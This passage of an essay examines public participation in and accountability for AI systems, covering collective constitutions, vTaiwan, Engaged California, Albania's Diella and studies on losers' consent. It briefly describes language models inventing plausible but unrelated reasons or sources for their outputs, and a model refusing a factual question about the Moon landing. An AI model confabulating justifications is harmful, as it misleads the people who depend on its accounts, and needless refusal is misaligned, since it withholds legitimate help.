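Each term is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree, the score is only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40), even though about three-quarters of all participants support the statement. The lowest score among the selected statements was 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups therefore needed about 85% in each, and even a statement with unanimous support in one group needed at least 72% in the other.

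*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That understates the protection for the smaller of the two groups, which could block anything it disliked, but it is fair for people outvoted within their own group. A statement that 95% of each group supported would score 0.90, regardless of its effect on the remaining 5%.

To set the cut-off, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Every principle had equal weight, although people probably cared about some more than others, and the model had to settle any conflicts between them.

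### How the public's model differed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from the principles.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's version in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human comparisons showed no significant difference in helpfulness. Anthropic's version led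 on harmlessness by 22 Elo points, which implies winning about 53 comparisons in 100. That lead was barely significant, and the paper's abstract describes the models as equivalent.

The political results were less expected. The public's model matched Americans' opinions slightly less closely than Anthropic's did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, people got the impartial assistant they had asked for, which is different from one that shares their views. The model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

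These differences fit the public's principles, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. The experiment is also old and is weak evidence of how current models would respond to similar principles.

Participants wrote most of the statements and cast all the votes. The researchers chose the population, wrote 21 starting statements (seven inspired by Anthropic's own principles), moderated the contributions, and picked the scoring formula and the length of the list. Anthropic kept its usual training methods and data. Participants saw no examples of how a principle would change a model's answers, and they could not discuss the statements with one another.

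Ovadya and colleagues place the experiment at L1. It would have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules beforehand for editing and accepting the public's principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them. Anthropic did train a research model on the full list, and it later used one of the public's principles to train a model that it released.

### Public input into the companies' current rules

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 prompts and explained the rankings, but did not vote on rules. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed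 with its rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences, because the AI model had already learned from data on human preferences. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI reviewed these internally, accepting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change the Spec's highest-ranked instructions, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

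OpenAI had some good reasons for keeping the final say. Participants had judged each answer in isolation, and someone can like a persuasive political answer without wanting a company to send similar ones to millions of voters. The process was still consultation, at L1. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such mechanisms as helping "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, which is a strong claim when OpenAI could reject every proposal.

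In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution with a 79-page document that gives reasons for its principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors and thanks external reviewers. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the outside contributors included experts in law, psychology and philosophy. Anthropic's web page for the constitution calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and notes that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Even if the public voted on the constitution, Anthropic could therefore still decide which models it covers.

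The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, notes that the new constitution never mentions the 2023 experiment, and concludes that Anthropic proved public input was possible and then ignored the evidence. The omission does not quite prove this, since the company may have used some of the public's ideas without saying so. But if it did, the public cannot tell which ones, and could not object if Anthropic later dropped them. Abiri argues more convincingly that publishing a constitution makes it transparent but does not give the people who live with it any authority over it. Lawfare likewise leaves open whether outside examiners will ever be able to amend Anthropic's constitution.

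For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had an AI system interview Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025 about their hopes and fears. About 80 times as many people took part as in 2023, but they were users rather than a sample of the public, and they answered an interviewer's questions instead of proposing and voting on rules. Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that the findings of such research feed into changes to Claude's behaviour. Both companies have collected public input since 2025, but neither has bound itself to follow it.

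### Who decides what is technical?

Ovadya and colleagues argue that many choices in AI development, such as which data to collect or what goal to set, depend heavily on values. They accept that non-experts should not make technical decisions, any more than they should diagnose diseases. A common argument for leaving final decisions to designers is that ordinary people know too little about AI, but citizens' assemblies have handled problems of similar complexity after hearing from experts.

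Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, proposes a similar limit on the public's role. Members of the public would form a body that questions experts about a system's effects, decides which values the system should embody and makes binding rules, but does not choose accuracy metrics or training sets. Because the experts could steer this body by deciding what information it receives, it would need a secretariat drawn from several disciplines, or experts who face adversarial questioning.

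These safeguards matter because people can disagree about which questions are technical and which are political. In the 2023 experiment, the moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, which was a technical reason at the time. An AI agent that can send emails could report a crime, so the question now is whether it should. Even at L3, an authority may set aside a decision that is not feasible, so whoever judges feasibility has considerable power. If the vendor tells the town that no digest can fit every concern on one page, residents need an independent engineer who can try to make one.

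Bachmann and colleagues see the same danger in the choice of architecture, where developers can easily cite technical requirements to dismiss public opinion. They suggest that experts first list the designs that could do the job, and that the public then choose among them or veto any it finds unacceptable, for example because they use too much energy. This works only if the experts do not limit the list to the design they already wanted.

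### Participation as publicity

A company can also gain from public participation without giving anything up. Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks participation should be binding, because otherwise it may be a cynical way to dispose of people's concerns. The danger grows when companies use the language of government. Meta's rules for its Oversight Board refer to "people" rather than customers, and the company has compared the board to a supreme court. If such language persuades legislators that democratic oversight already exists, they may see less need to create it.

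The word "democratising" adds to the confusion. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that people use it in four ways: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, sharing its profits, and giving people a say in its governance. A company can let more people use its AI without giving them a say in how it is governed. These two goals can also conflict, since a public with control over a dangerous system might vote to restrict access to it.

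Ovadya and colleagues reply that a shared scale makes exaggeration easier to expose. People can ask a company that advertises a "public constitution" whether it promised to adopt the result, which determines whether it is at L1 or L3. They also see early experiments as practice for running processes that could later have more power. The 2023 experiment showed that a company could train a working model on the public's principles with little loss in performance. But if early experiments serve as practice, companies should move up the levels over time, and the record since then does not yet support this. OpenAI's 2025 exercise was still L1, and Anthropic's interviews gave people no rules to vote on.

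### Should existing institutions do this instead?

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, doubts that wider participation is the right goal, even if companies are sincere. He has five objections. The call for participation rests on weak grounds, because the use of AI does not by itself create a demand for this kind of legitimation. Wider participation duplicates existing governance. It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice. It is morally short-sighted, so a popular process creates oversights and moral problems of its own. And it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. He would instead improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already make and carry out collective decisions.

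The town illustrates the objection about resources. If the council used five AI systems and held a vote at each of the eight decision points, residents would face 40 votes. Retired people and organised groups would probably take part in most of them, and a parent with two jobs in very few. A small panel chosen by lot and paid for its time would reduce the burden. Ovadya and colleagues would also reserve democratic processes mainly for decisions that affect third parties, are hard to opt out of, and have effects large enough to justify the expense. By that test, residents should probably vote on whether the digest must include every concern and leave the training batch size to engineers.

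Ovadya and colleagues answer the charge of duplication by arguing that governments are necessary but not sufficient. They reason that companies know more about their systems and can act faster than legislators, that AI crosses borders, and that some governments are undemocratic. Companies do have more knowledge and speed, but these are also sources of the power that critics want to limit, so they support public processes inside companies only if those processes can overrule the company. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* argues that external democratic control is too limited because AI already influences the democratic processes meant to exercise it. A voter who learns about AI policy from a chatbot is one example. This weakens the case for relying on elections alone, although AI could distort a citizens' assembly just as easily.

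### Weak and strong democratic control

The more modest of Bogiatzis-Gibbons's two standards, "weak" democratic control, is close to what Himmelreich wants. It covers only the state's own use of AI. Governments must disclose which systems they use and why, and must submit to a supervisor independent of the executive. They must also have a specific legal power to use AI systems, which they don't need for ordinary software such as a word processor. The model for the supervisor is the "control" branch of government that the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen proposed and Taiwan partly adopted. That branch can audit public bodies, censure officials and order corrections. An equivalent for AI could restrict or halt a system.

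This standard is weak only by comparison, and in 2024 Bogiatzis-Gibbons judged that probably no existing arrangement met it. Even the public registers of AI systems in Helsinki and Amsterdam, which were ahead of most, often lacked basic figures on accuracy or fairness. In the town, weak control would stop the council from quietly introducing software to read residents' comments, but it would give nobody a say over how the developer trained the model.

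"Strong" control extends to private companies and gives a voice to the people a system affects. A national citizens' assembly would set the general purposes and values of AI, and later assemblies would revisit them as the technology changed. Other bodies would make binding rules for particular fields. A body for the care of older people, for example, might include older people, care-home staff and managers, and relatives who care for someone at home.

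Even under strong control, the public would not make most engineering decisions. Bogiatzis-Gibbons distinguishes operating a technology, deciding who may use it and where, setting its design, permitting or banning particular uses, and controlling what anyone may build. The assemblies would mainly permit or ban uses, and would sometimes decide who may use a system in a particular workplace. They would usually influence design only indirectly, such as through an equality law that some designs cannot satisfy. Bachmann and colleagues instead want public input at every stage. The narrower proposal would take much less of people's time and require much less knowledge, but a ban can stop a bad use of a model without producing a model that anyone would have chosen.

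National assemblies would have power over developers that a single town lacks, because a country can keep out a system that breaks its rules. But countries' rules may conflict if, for example, one requires models to answer political questions and another forbids it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would have international forums press governments to compromise, but expects the forums' decisions would be difficult to make legally binding on states.

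## Who answers for a decision when AI systems are in use

Governments already use AI to process what citizens tell them, before assemblies or treaties have settled who should control it. To see who answers for the result, it helps to ask how much force the output had, who chose the question and the system's settings, whether participants could inspect and challenge the result, and whether anyone faced consequences for a mistake. The last question matters most for accountability, which Bovens defines as requiring a forum that can impose consequences.

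### vTaiwan and Recursive Public

vTaiwan began in 2014, when a Taiwanese minister asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to build a way for citizens to discuss laws on digital matters. In 2015 it took up the dispute over Uber. Taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers voted on one another's statements on Pol.is. The government drew on points of agreement, such as insurance for passengers, when it rewrote the taxi rules.

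vTaiwan's output was advisory, and a topic normally went ahead only if the responsible ministry agreed to take part, so the government could keep awkward subjects off the agenda. Participants could inspect much of the process because volunteers published the voting data and officials discussed the results in open meetings. The software only grouped votes, which left less room for hidden errors than a written summary does. But a ministry that ignored the result risked only criticism. Ministries used vTaiwan less after 2018, and participants could not make them resume using it.

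In 2023 vTaiwan's volunteers and Chatham House, a British policy institute, ran Recursive Public, the project on priorities for AI policy. OpenAI paid for it with a $100,000 grant, one of ten for experiments in public input. OpenAI was also one of the companies the advice concerned, and it had not promised to follow any of it. Its 2025 consultation on the rules for its own models also left every decision to the company. Taiwanese voters cannot vote out OpenAI's leaders for ignoring them, as they could a government.

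### Engaged California

California has published unusually frank details of how it used AI in a consultation. In July 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state's Office of Data and Innovation to ask state employees how to make government more efficient, according to ACSS's *Engaged California Deliberative Democracy Survey Results* (2026). Over ten weeks, 1,469 employees left 2,477 comments on Engaged California, a state programme for public discussion.

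In *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees*, the Office of Data and Innovation explains that it first wanted to rank the most popular solutions. It told a language model to extract a problem and a solution from each comment, but the comments were too long and varied to match with one another, so it instead sorted them into 10 themes and 65 subthemes. Researchers built the categories by hand from a random sample, the model applied them to the remaining comments, and engineers compared its labels with the researchers'.

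Most comments received four subthemes or fewer, but when the model could not place a comment, it sometimes applied all 65. Such errors distort small subthemes the most. If 20 comments wrongly get every label, a subtheme that 200 employees raised grows by 10%, to 220, while one that ten employees raised triples to 30. The office rewrote the model's instructions and labelled the remaining difficult cases by hand.

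Readers could browse the labelled comments, which is more than most consultations offer. However, the Office of Data and Innovation's own staff did all the checks, and its account mentions no way for an employee to dispute a label. It is also hard to tell what the comments changed, because although the office cites a website of efficiency gains across the state, among other follow-up, a list of successes does not show which ideas the state rejected or why.

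A second consultation, on AI and work, was open to all Californians from 7 May to 2 July 2026. Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) states that small-group discussions have since begun and a report will follow later in the year. According to the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*, participants' answers help set the topics for these discussions, and a lottery among those who expressed interest decides who joins. The California Governor's Office promised groups "reflective of the California workforce" in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). A lottery among volunteers will not produce such groups unless the organisers correct for who volunteered.

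The output is again advisory, since the aim is to find actions that Californians would like the government to consider. The office's director told Government Technology that the programme supplements existing ways of consulting the public. If the state ignores the report, participants, like those in vTaiwan, can only complain and vote.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's National Agency for Information Society built an AI system called Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). Diella was at first an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister, and he later said it would oversee public procurement to reduce corruption (Brojka, 2026, *AI in public Procurement*).

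Ministers normally have the power to bind the state, but Diella's legal power was unclear from the start. Semini (2025) reported for the Associated Press that its avatar told parliament, "I am not here to replace people but to help them." President Bajram Begaj did not call the role a ministerial post. Analysts cited in Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* thought the president's mandate gave Rama authority over Diella's "creation and functioning". If they are right, Rama should answer for what Diella does.

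The speech to parliament also claimed that Diella had "no personal ambition or interests". This is the best argument for using software against corruption, since software has no motive to take bribes. But people still write its criteria, decide which documents it receives and can change both. In September 2026 the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig public tenders, according to a news agency report in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation is not a finding of guilt, and the investigation does not show that anyone tampered with Diella, but it does show why a system's lack of motives offers little reassurance when the people who run it may have motives of their own.

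Rama has continued to support the project. Eight days after that report, he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the country's decisions.

The actor Anila Bisha is suing the government over the use of her face and voice for Diella. She told the German broadcaster DW that she had sometimes feared what her digital double would say, including in parliament. Her case could establish who may use her likeness, but it would not help a company find out why it lost a tender. The company would need the criteria, a written reason for the decision and a body staffed by people with the power to reopen the tender.

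### Fifty cases in 22 countries

Most uses of AI in public participation attract far less attention. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung co-financed, examines 50 of them in 22 countries. The most common tools sort and summarise what people say, answer participants' questions or translate. Of the 50 cases, 32 were pilots or one-off projects, and most were local. The report draws its cases from desk research and warns that its findings do not generalise to every use of AI in participation.

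The study classifies the tools by task, by whether they serve the public or officials behind the scenes, and by the problem they might solve. This classification helps an official choose a tool, but it doesn't show how many outputs were binding or how often anyone answered for an error.

Accountability takes time, so the large number of pilots is a bad sign. A city can try out a start-up's software, publish a report and close the project before anyone knows whether the report influenced a decision. By the time they know, the staff may have moved on and the vendor may have changed its product. The OECD also finds that consultations in general often have little connection to decisions, partly because politicians lack the will to act on them, and accepts that AI cannot fix this.

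The most serious consequences the study describes came from an AI system in the Netherlands that wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraudulently claiming childcare benefits. The authorities made the families repay the money, and the government collapsed after the scandal. The families knew something had happened because they received demands for money, but a resident whose comment is left out of a digest receives no notice and may never realise there is anything to complain about.

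### Can an AI system be accountable?

Revel and Pénigaud argue that the system cannot answer for its own mistakes, because a language model can generate plausible reasons for almost anything. If a resident asks why the digest omitted flooding, the model might reply that few people mentioned it, and give the next resident a different reason. Both reasons could be unrelated to how it produced the digest. An accountable actor has to maintain a consistent position so that others know what to expect from it. Companies, churches and states can do this even though they are not individual people.

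Revel and Pénigaud acknowledge that people, like AI systems, invent reasons for what they have done, but think liability is part of the difference between them. A judge or an elected official can suffer for misapplying a principle, and is supposed to care about the principle.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reach the same conclusion by asking what makes penalties work. People have a lasting aversion to losing their job, status or freedom, so the threat of losing them influences what they do. A developer can build an AI system that responds to penalties, but its operator can remove that response or delete the memory of the penalty. On their argument, then, a model that seemed to fear deletion would be no more accountable than one that didn't. Other philosophers have suggested that people could censure a misbehaving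 system by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson say that calling this responsibility is like swatting a fly and calling the fly a moral agent. They regard such measures as ordinary security work.

They nevertheless think that governments can use AI and remain accountable, because governments can assign the duties to people. Their framework has three conditions:

- Clear and just lines of human accountability must cover every decision that AI affects.
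- People must be able to verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
- The system must not weaken a bureaucracy's ability to carry out the law faithfully or to keep the state stable over the long term.

The third condition is partly about having officials with different moral outlooks. They correct one another, and some will question or report a bad order. If one AI system replaces their judgement, the state may carry out a new government's instructions faster but become less resistant to extreme ones.

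The first condition also covers vendors and consultants, since some official who ultimately answers to the public must be responsible for what they supply. An official may cite an AI output as a reason for a decision, much as she would a procedure or a precedent, but she remains responsible for relying on it.

This is a good answer to the question of who should take the blame, but it does not meet the objection that citizens should have equal control. A council could accept full responsibility for a model that gives some residents' comments less weight than others'.

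The second condition is also harder to meet than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They argue that officials can always check what a system does without knowing how it works, as long as people can read its inputs and outputs. Their example is a system that highlights the disputed points in two documents, which a person can check by reading both. But nobody can check a summary of 50,000 responses this way without giving up the time the system saved.

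Omissions are especially hard to catch. When the UK government tested its Consult tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, the tool identified themes well but had difficulty finding missing ones, according to the OECD. Reading a random sample of the responses helps, but a small sample can easily miss a group as small as the town's eight riverside residents.

### Where responsibility gets lost

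Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement an "ethics sink" when responsibility disappears because people wrongly blame a machine. A human face and an official title make this mistake easier. If an Albanian tender goes wrong and reporters ask what Diella did, fewer people may ask who wrote the criteria. Schmitz and Bryson consider such confusion a product of design, so the people who choose the face and the title are also responsible for it.

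Blame can also fall on a person who had no real control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A junior official with one afternoon to approve a summary of 50,000 responses is in this position. For this reason, Schmitz and Bryson insist that an accountable person needs real discretion as well as something to lose.

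The usual problem between an agency and its vendor is that the agency is formally in charge of a system that only the vendor understands. The OECD reports that public bodies without technical skills often buy AI tools from outside, which costs more and can leave them unable to switch suppliers. The vendor may in turn depend on a developer that can change the underlying model at any time.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites a warning by the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron that agencies may end up making rules by revising a model instead of consulting the public. In the town, an update to the model could change which concerns reach the council, even if there was no vote, no notice and no decision by anyone who works there.

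Responsibility is easier to assign for a particular fault than for "the AI". A missing or ignored flood warning, for example, could have several causes.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions asked for only five themes | Whoever wrote or approved them | Dated instructions with a name attached |
| A new model mentions flooding less often | The vendor, by testing it, or the council, by demanding a test | Digests by both models of the same comments |
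| The developer changed the model without notice | The developer | The model version used for each digest |
| An official approved the digest without reading any comments | The official, or a manager who allowed no time | A record of the checks and the hours allowed |
| The digest mentioned flooding, but the council chose the road | The councillors | Their published reasons |

This evidence at least lets residents direct their complaint to the right place. Without it, the vendor can blame the council's instructions, the council can blame the model, and the developer can point out that it never sold anything to the town. The last row needs no technical evidence, and a council that blames the AI for its own choice is avoiding the question of who is responsible.

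### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, American courts have considered a developer's continuing influence over its models. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

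The litigation continues. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), but the September ruling still stood in mid-November. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

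The ruling is good evidence that buying access to a model does not settle who controls it, although it concerns what Anthropic could do and is not evidence that the company had interfered with a model in use. The worry resembles the idea of non-domination, on which a power to interfere is objectionable even if nobody uses it. Schmitz and Bryson had warned in 2025 that an AI system on which a government depends could become a tool of blackmail, or could disappear if its provider lost interest. A town of 100 voters has the same problem as the Pentagon, but without the bargaining power of a very large customer that has its own lawyers and engineers.

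However, removing the developer's influence would not necessarily give the public more control. The limits Anthropic wanted would have restrained the government, and people who fear mass surveillance might welcome them whoever imposed them. But a company can drop its own limits at any time. A law against mass surveillance would bind the agency whichever developer it used, and voters could hold legislators responsible for passing or repealing it.

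### Remedies

One proposal is to trace every statement in a summary to the comments it is based on. Asking the model for its sources is the easiest way to do this, but Revel and Pénigaud call it "highly precarious" because models invent facts and adjust their answers to how a question is phrased. California's method is safer because its system attached labels to the comments themselves, so a reader can open a subtheme and see what employees wrote.

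Links from the summary to the comments let readers find invented claims. Each comment should also link to the summary, so that the person who wrote it can see whether it was left out. If the eight riverside residents could look up their comments and see that none had been included in the summary, they could object before the council voted. They would still need to read any linked passage to check that it kept their meaning.

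Authorities could also publish their settings. California's Office of Data and Innovation keeps its instructions in a system that records every version, so it knows which instructions and models it used. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, launched in 2022, describes algorithms the government uses and explains how to object to a decision based on one. Abiri would add public rulebooks, a log of changes and a statement of reasons. Publishing the exact instructions would let people write comments designed to exploit them. A council could reduce this risk by publishing the general rules before the consultation and the full instructions after it closes.

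Published settings achieve little unless someone with power examines them. A California bill, AB 2103, would help. According to the Legislature's analysis, it would require the Office of Data and Innovation to report each year on every Engaged California consultation. The report would include the platform, the data sources, the recommendations and what happened to the previous year's recommendations. It would go to the Joint Legislative Budget Committee, whose members can ask why recommendations were not acted on and have a say over the programme's funding. The bill would also let the office accept outside funding but bar funders from choosing topics, which would rule out one of the conflicts of interest in a project like Recursive Public.

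With a right of appeal to a person, residents could challenge a decision themselves. Abiri proposes an impartial second look with published deadlines, full access for the reviewer, and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule behind it. Correcting the rule matters in the town because adding the flood barrier to this year's digest would still leave next year's limited to five themes. Rights of appeal usually apply to decisions about a person, such as a refused benefit, but a digest formally decides nothing. The town would therefore have to create a right to challenge the digest and delay the vote until the reviewer had replied.

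Publicly owned or open software could reduce dependence on vendors and developers. The OECD notes that the ten highest-rated platforms for citizen participation in a 2025 rating by People Powered, an organisation that promotes participatory democracy, were all open source. Open source is harder to define for AI, because a developer can release a model's parameters but keep its training data secret. But a council with a copy of the parameters can keep using the version it tested, even if the developer later changes or withdraws the model. Finland's University of Turku worked with the company SiloAI on Poro, a family of open models for European languages that runs on a publicly funded supercomputer. A small town could share such a model with others instead of paying for its own.

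Public ownership moves control from a company to the state, which is not always safer. A state agency built Diella, and Albanians still have to ask who oversees that agency. Publicly owned software would therefore still need the kind of independent supervisor that Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes.

These remedies work only if someone has a duty to act. Before a consultation opens, the town could name one official with the authority and time to withdraw a faulty digest. It could also require the vendor to hand over the records or lose part of its fee. If the flood warning went missing again, residents would know whom to question, and that official could not reply that the machine had made the decision.

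## Whether people accept decisions that AI helped to make

Suppose the digest includes the flood warning, someone is accountable for it, and the library still wins. The eight residents by the river must then help pay for the library while their cellars flood. Political scientists call people's willingness to accept such a defeat "losers' consent". *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?* (Blais, Bol and Plescia, 2026) treats it as a key indicator of a healthy democracy. Every vote leaves some people on the losing side, and forcing all of them to comply would take up most of a council's time.

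People accept defeat more easily if they think the procedure was fair. They can then believe that they lost because more people disagreed with them, not because someone rigged the count, and that they might win next time.

### How much a fair procedure can do

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016), Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues argue that procedures affect acceptance less than many researchers believe. They argue that acceptance depends mainly on whether people get the outcome they want, and that governments can do little to increase it by changing how they decide. Fairness may still be a minimum requirement, since Esaiasson says in the University of Gothenburg's *Good loser messages support democracy* that accepting a political loss depends on everyone having followed the rules.

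*Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* describes an Irish experiment from early 2019 in which 2,146 people voted in three mock referendums and researchers decided at random whether each person won or lost. After the first vote, losers' willingness to accept the decision was 1.79 points lower than winners' on a seven-point scale. Losing three times in a row also slightly reduced satisfaction with democracy and trust in political institutions, though losing once or twice did not. The riverside residents could lose every budget vote for years, so a fair count may do less each time to reconcile them to the result.

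Blais and colleagues asked 5,370 German adults to rate how acceptable they found hypothetical election results, on a scale from 0 to 10. Supporters of the Greens gave an average rating of 5.52 when the far-right Alternative for Germany was outside the government and 2.46 when it was included. This shows that losing matters a great deal. The survey did not vary how fair the elections were, so it is not evidence that fairness matters little.

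### Letting losers hear from the other side

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether people would more readily accept a decision that went against them if AI showed them who had disagreed and why. In one part of their two-part system, an AI interviewer talks with each person for about 45 minutes about their life, their work and three policies: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic workers over foreign applicants.

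The other part is a display that shows the interviewees as avatars on a chart once someone has voted on a proposal. An avatar's horizontal position shows how strongly the language model GPT-4.1 predicts that the person supports the proposal, and its vertical position shows how relevant the person's experiences are. The predictions put interviewees on the correct side 82% of the time, and users could dispute their own placement. Each user had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to extracts from their interviews. One user reconsidered a preference for hiring locals first after hearing a healthcare worker describe labour shortages.

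The researchers tested both parts on 181 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 42 did the interview and saw the display, 48 did only the interview, 44 saw only the display, and 47 did neither. Everyone voted on the three proposals and then saw every decision go against them, because the researchers had scripted the results.

Fulay and colleagues estimated the effects with this equation:

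Y = β₀ + β₁AI + β₂Viz + β₃(AI × Viz) + controls

Y is an outcome such as trust, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. AI is 1 for people who did the interview and 0 for everyone else, and Viz is coded the same way for the display. The controls include age, income and political orientation. For trust, β₂ was 0.71 and β₃ was −0.53. The display therefore raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not done the interview, but by only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) among those who had. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

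| Outcome | Effect of the display without the interview | Effect of the display after the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Understanding how decisions were reached | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Respect for other participants | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Learning about others' views | 1.42 | 1.07 |
| Curiosity about others | −0.10 | −0.04 |
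| Willingness to interact with others | −0.14 | 0.00 |

The study measured perceived legitimacy by four outcomes. The evidence is strong for trust and understanding but borderline for compliance and feeling heard (p = 0.06 for both). The display did not make people more curious about one another or more willing to interact, and some feared that a conversation would end badly. It also barely changed their support for the policies.

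The interview alone made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on trust. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, the smaller effects are the relevant ones for a town that interviews everybody. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the researchers recruited the interviewees first and invited them back a week later, then recruited new people for the other two groups. The groups may therefore also have differed in patience or commitment.

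The study's evidence on losers' consent is mixed. The display raised people's willingness to abide by the specific decisions, but it hardly affected whether they would "still adhere" to decisions they disagreed with. The overall gain in willingness to comply, 0.34, is also small compared with the gap between winners and losers in the Irish experiment, which was more than one standard deviation. This comparison is rough because the studies used different questions in different countries, but it fits Esaiasson and colleagues' view that outcomes matter more than procedures.

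The study also does not show that AI was responsible for the gains. People without the display saw only the result and a brief justification. A page of voters' reasons collected by a clerk might have worked just as well.

### The AI penalty

Many people will decide whether to join a consultation knowing only that it uses AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, measured how AI use affects people's interest in taking part. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas to match the adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks from a list of 12, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating. The descriptions assigned three of the six tasks, chosen at random, to AI and the other three to humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality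 of the process.

Giving a task to AI lowered people's interest by 0.30 points and their quality ratings by 0.29. These drops are about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, so the "AI penalty" was small on average. It was larger among people who saw great risks or few benefits in AI, and it mostly disappeared among those with the opposite views. People disliked AI most for summarising, organising arguments and combining opinions, the tasks where researchers tend to expect the most from it. They had no clear objection to AI fact-checkers.

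A small average effect can still change who takes part. Suppose half of the town's 100 residents distrust AI, and 20 people from each half would normally send in comments. If five of the sceptics stay away because an AI system will write the digest, sceptics fall from 50% to 43% of commenters. This could bias the choice of project if, for example, older residents were both more sceptical of AI and more likely to want the road repaired. Even a perfectly accurate digest could not correct this bias, because the system would never receive those five people's comments.

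The German participants judged descriptions, whereas people who used the Habermas Machine tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience may reduce the penalty. But people have to decide whether to take part before they have used the system, so good results for participants may not persuade those who stayed away.

### More trust, less sense of control

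Trust in a government and a sense of control over it can move in opposite directions. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) showed this in an experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, also recruited through Prolific. Each person read three short texts, on tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessment in bail decisions. Each text described either human officials doing the work or an AI system doing it with clear benefits. Some of the AI texts added one of three warnings: that the government would come to depend on the system, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that nobody could fully understand how it reached them.

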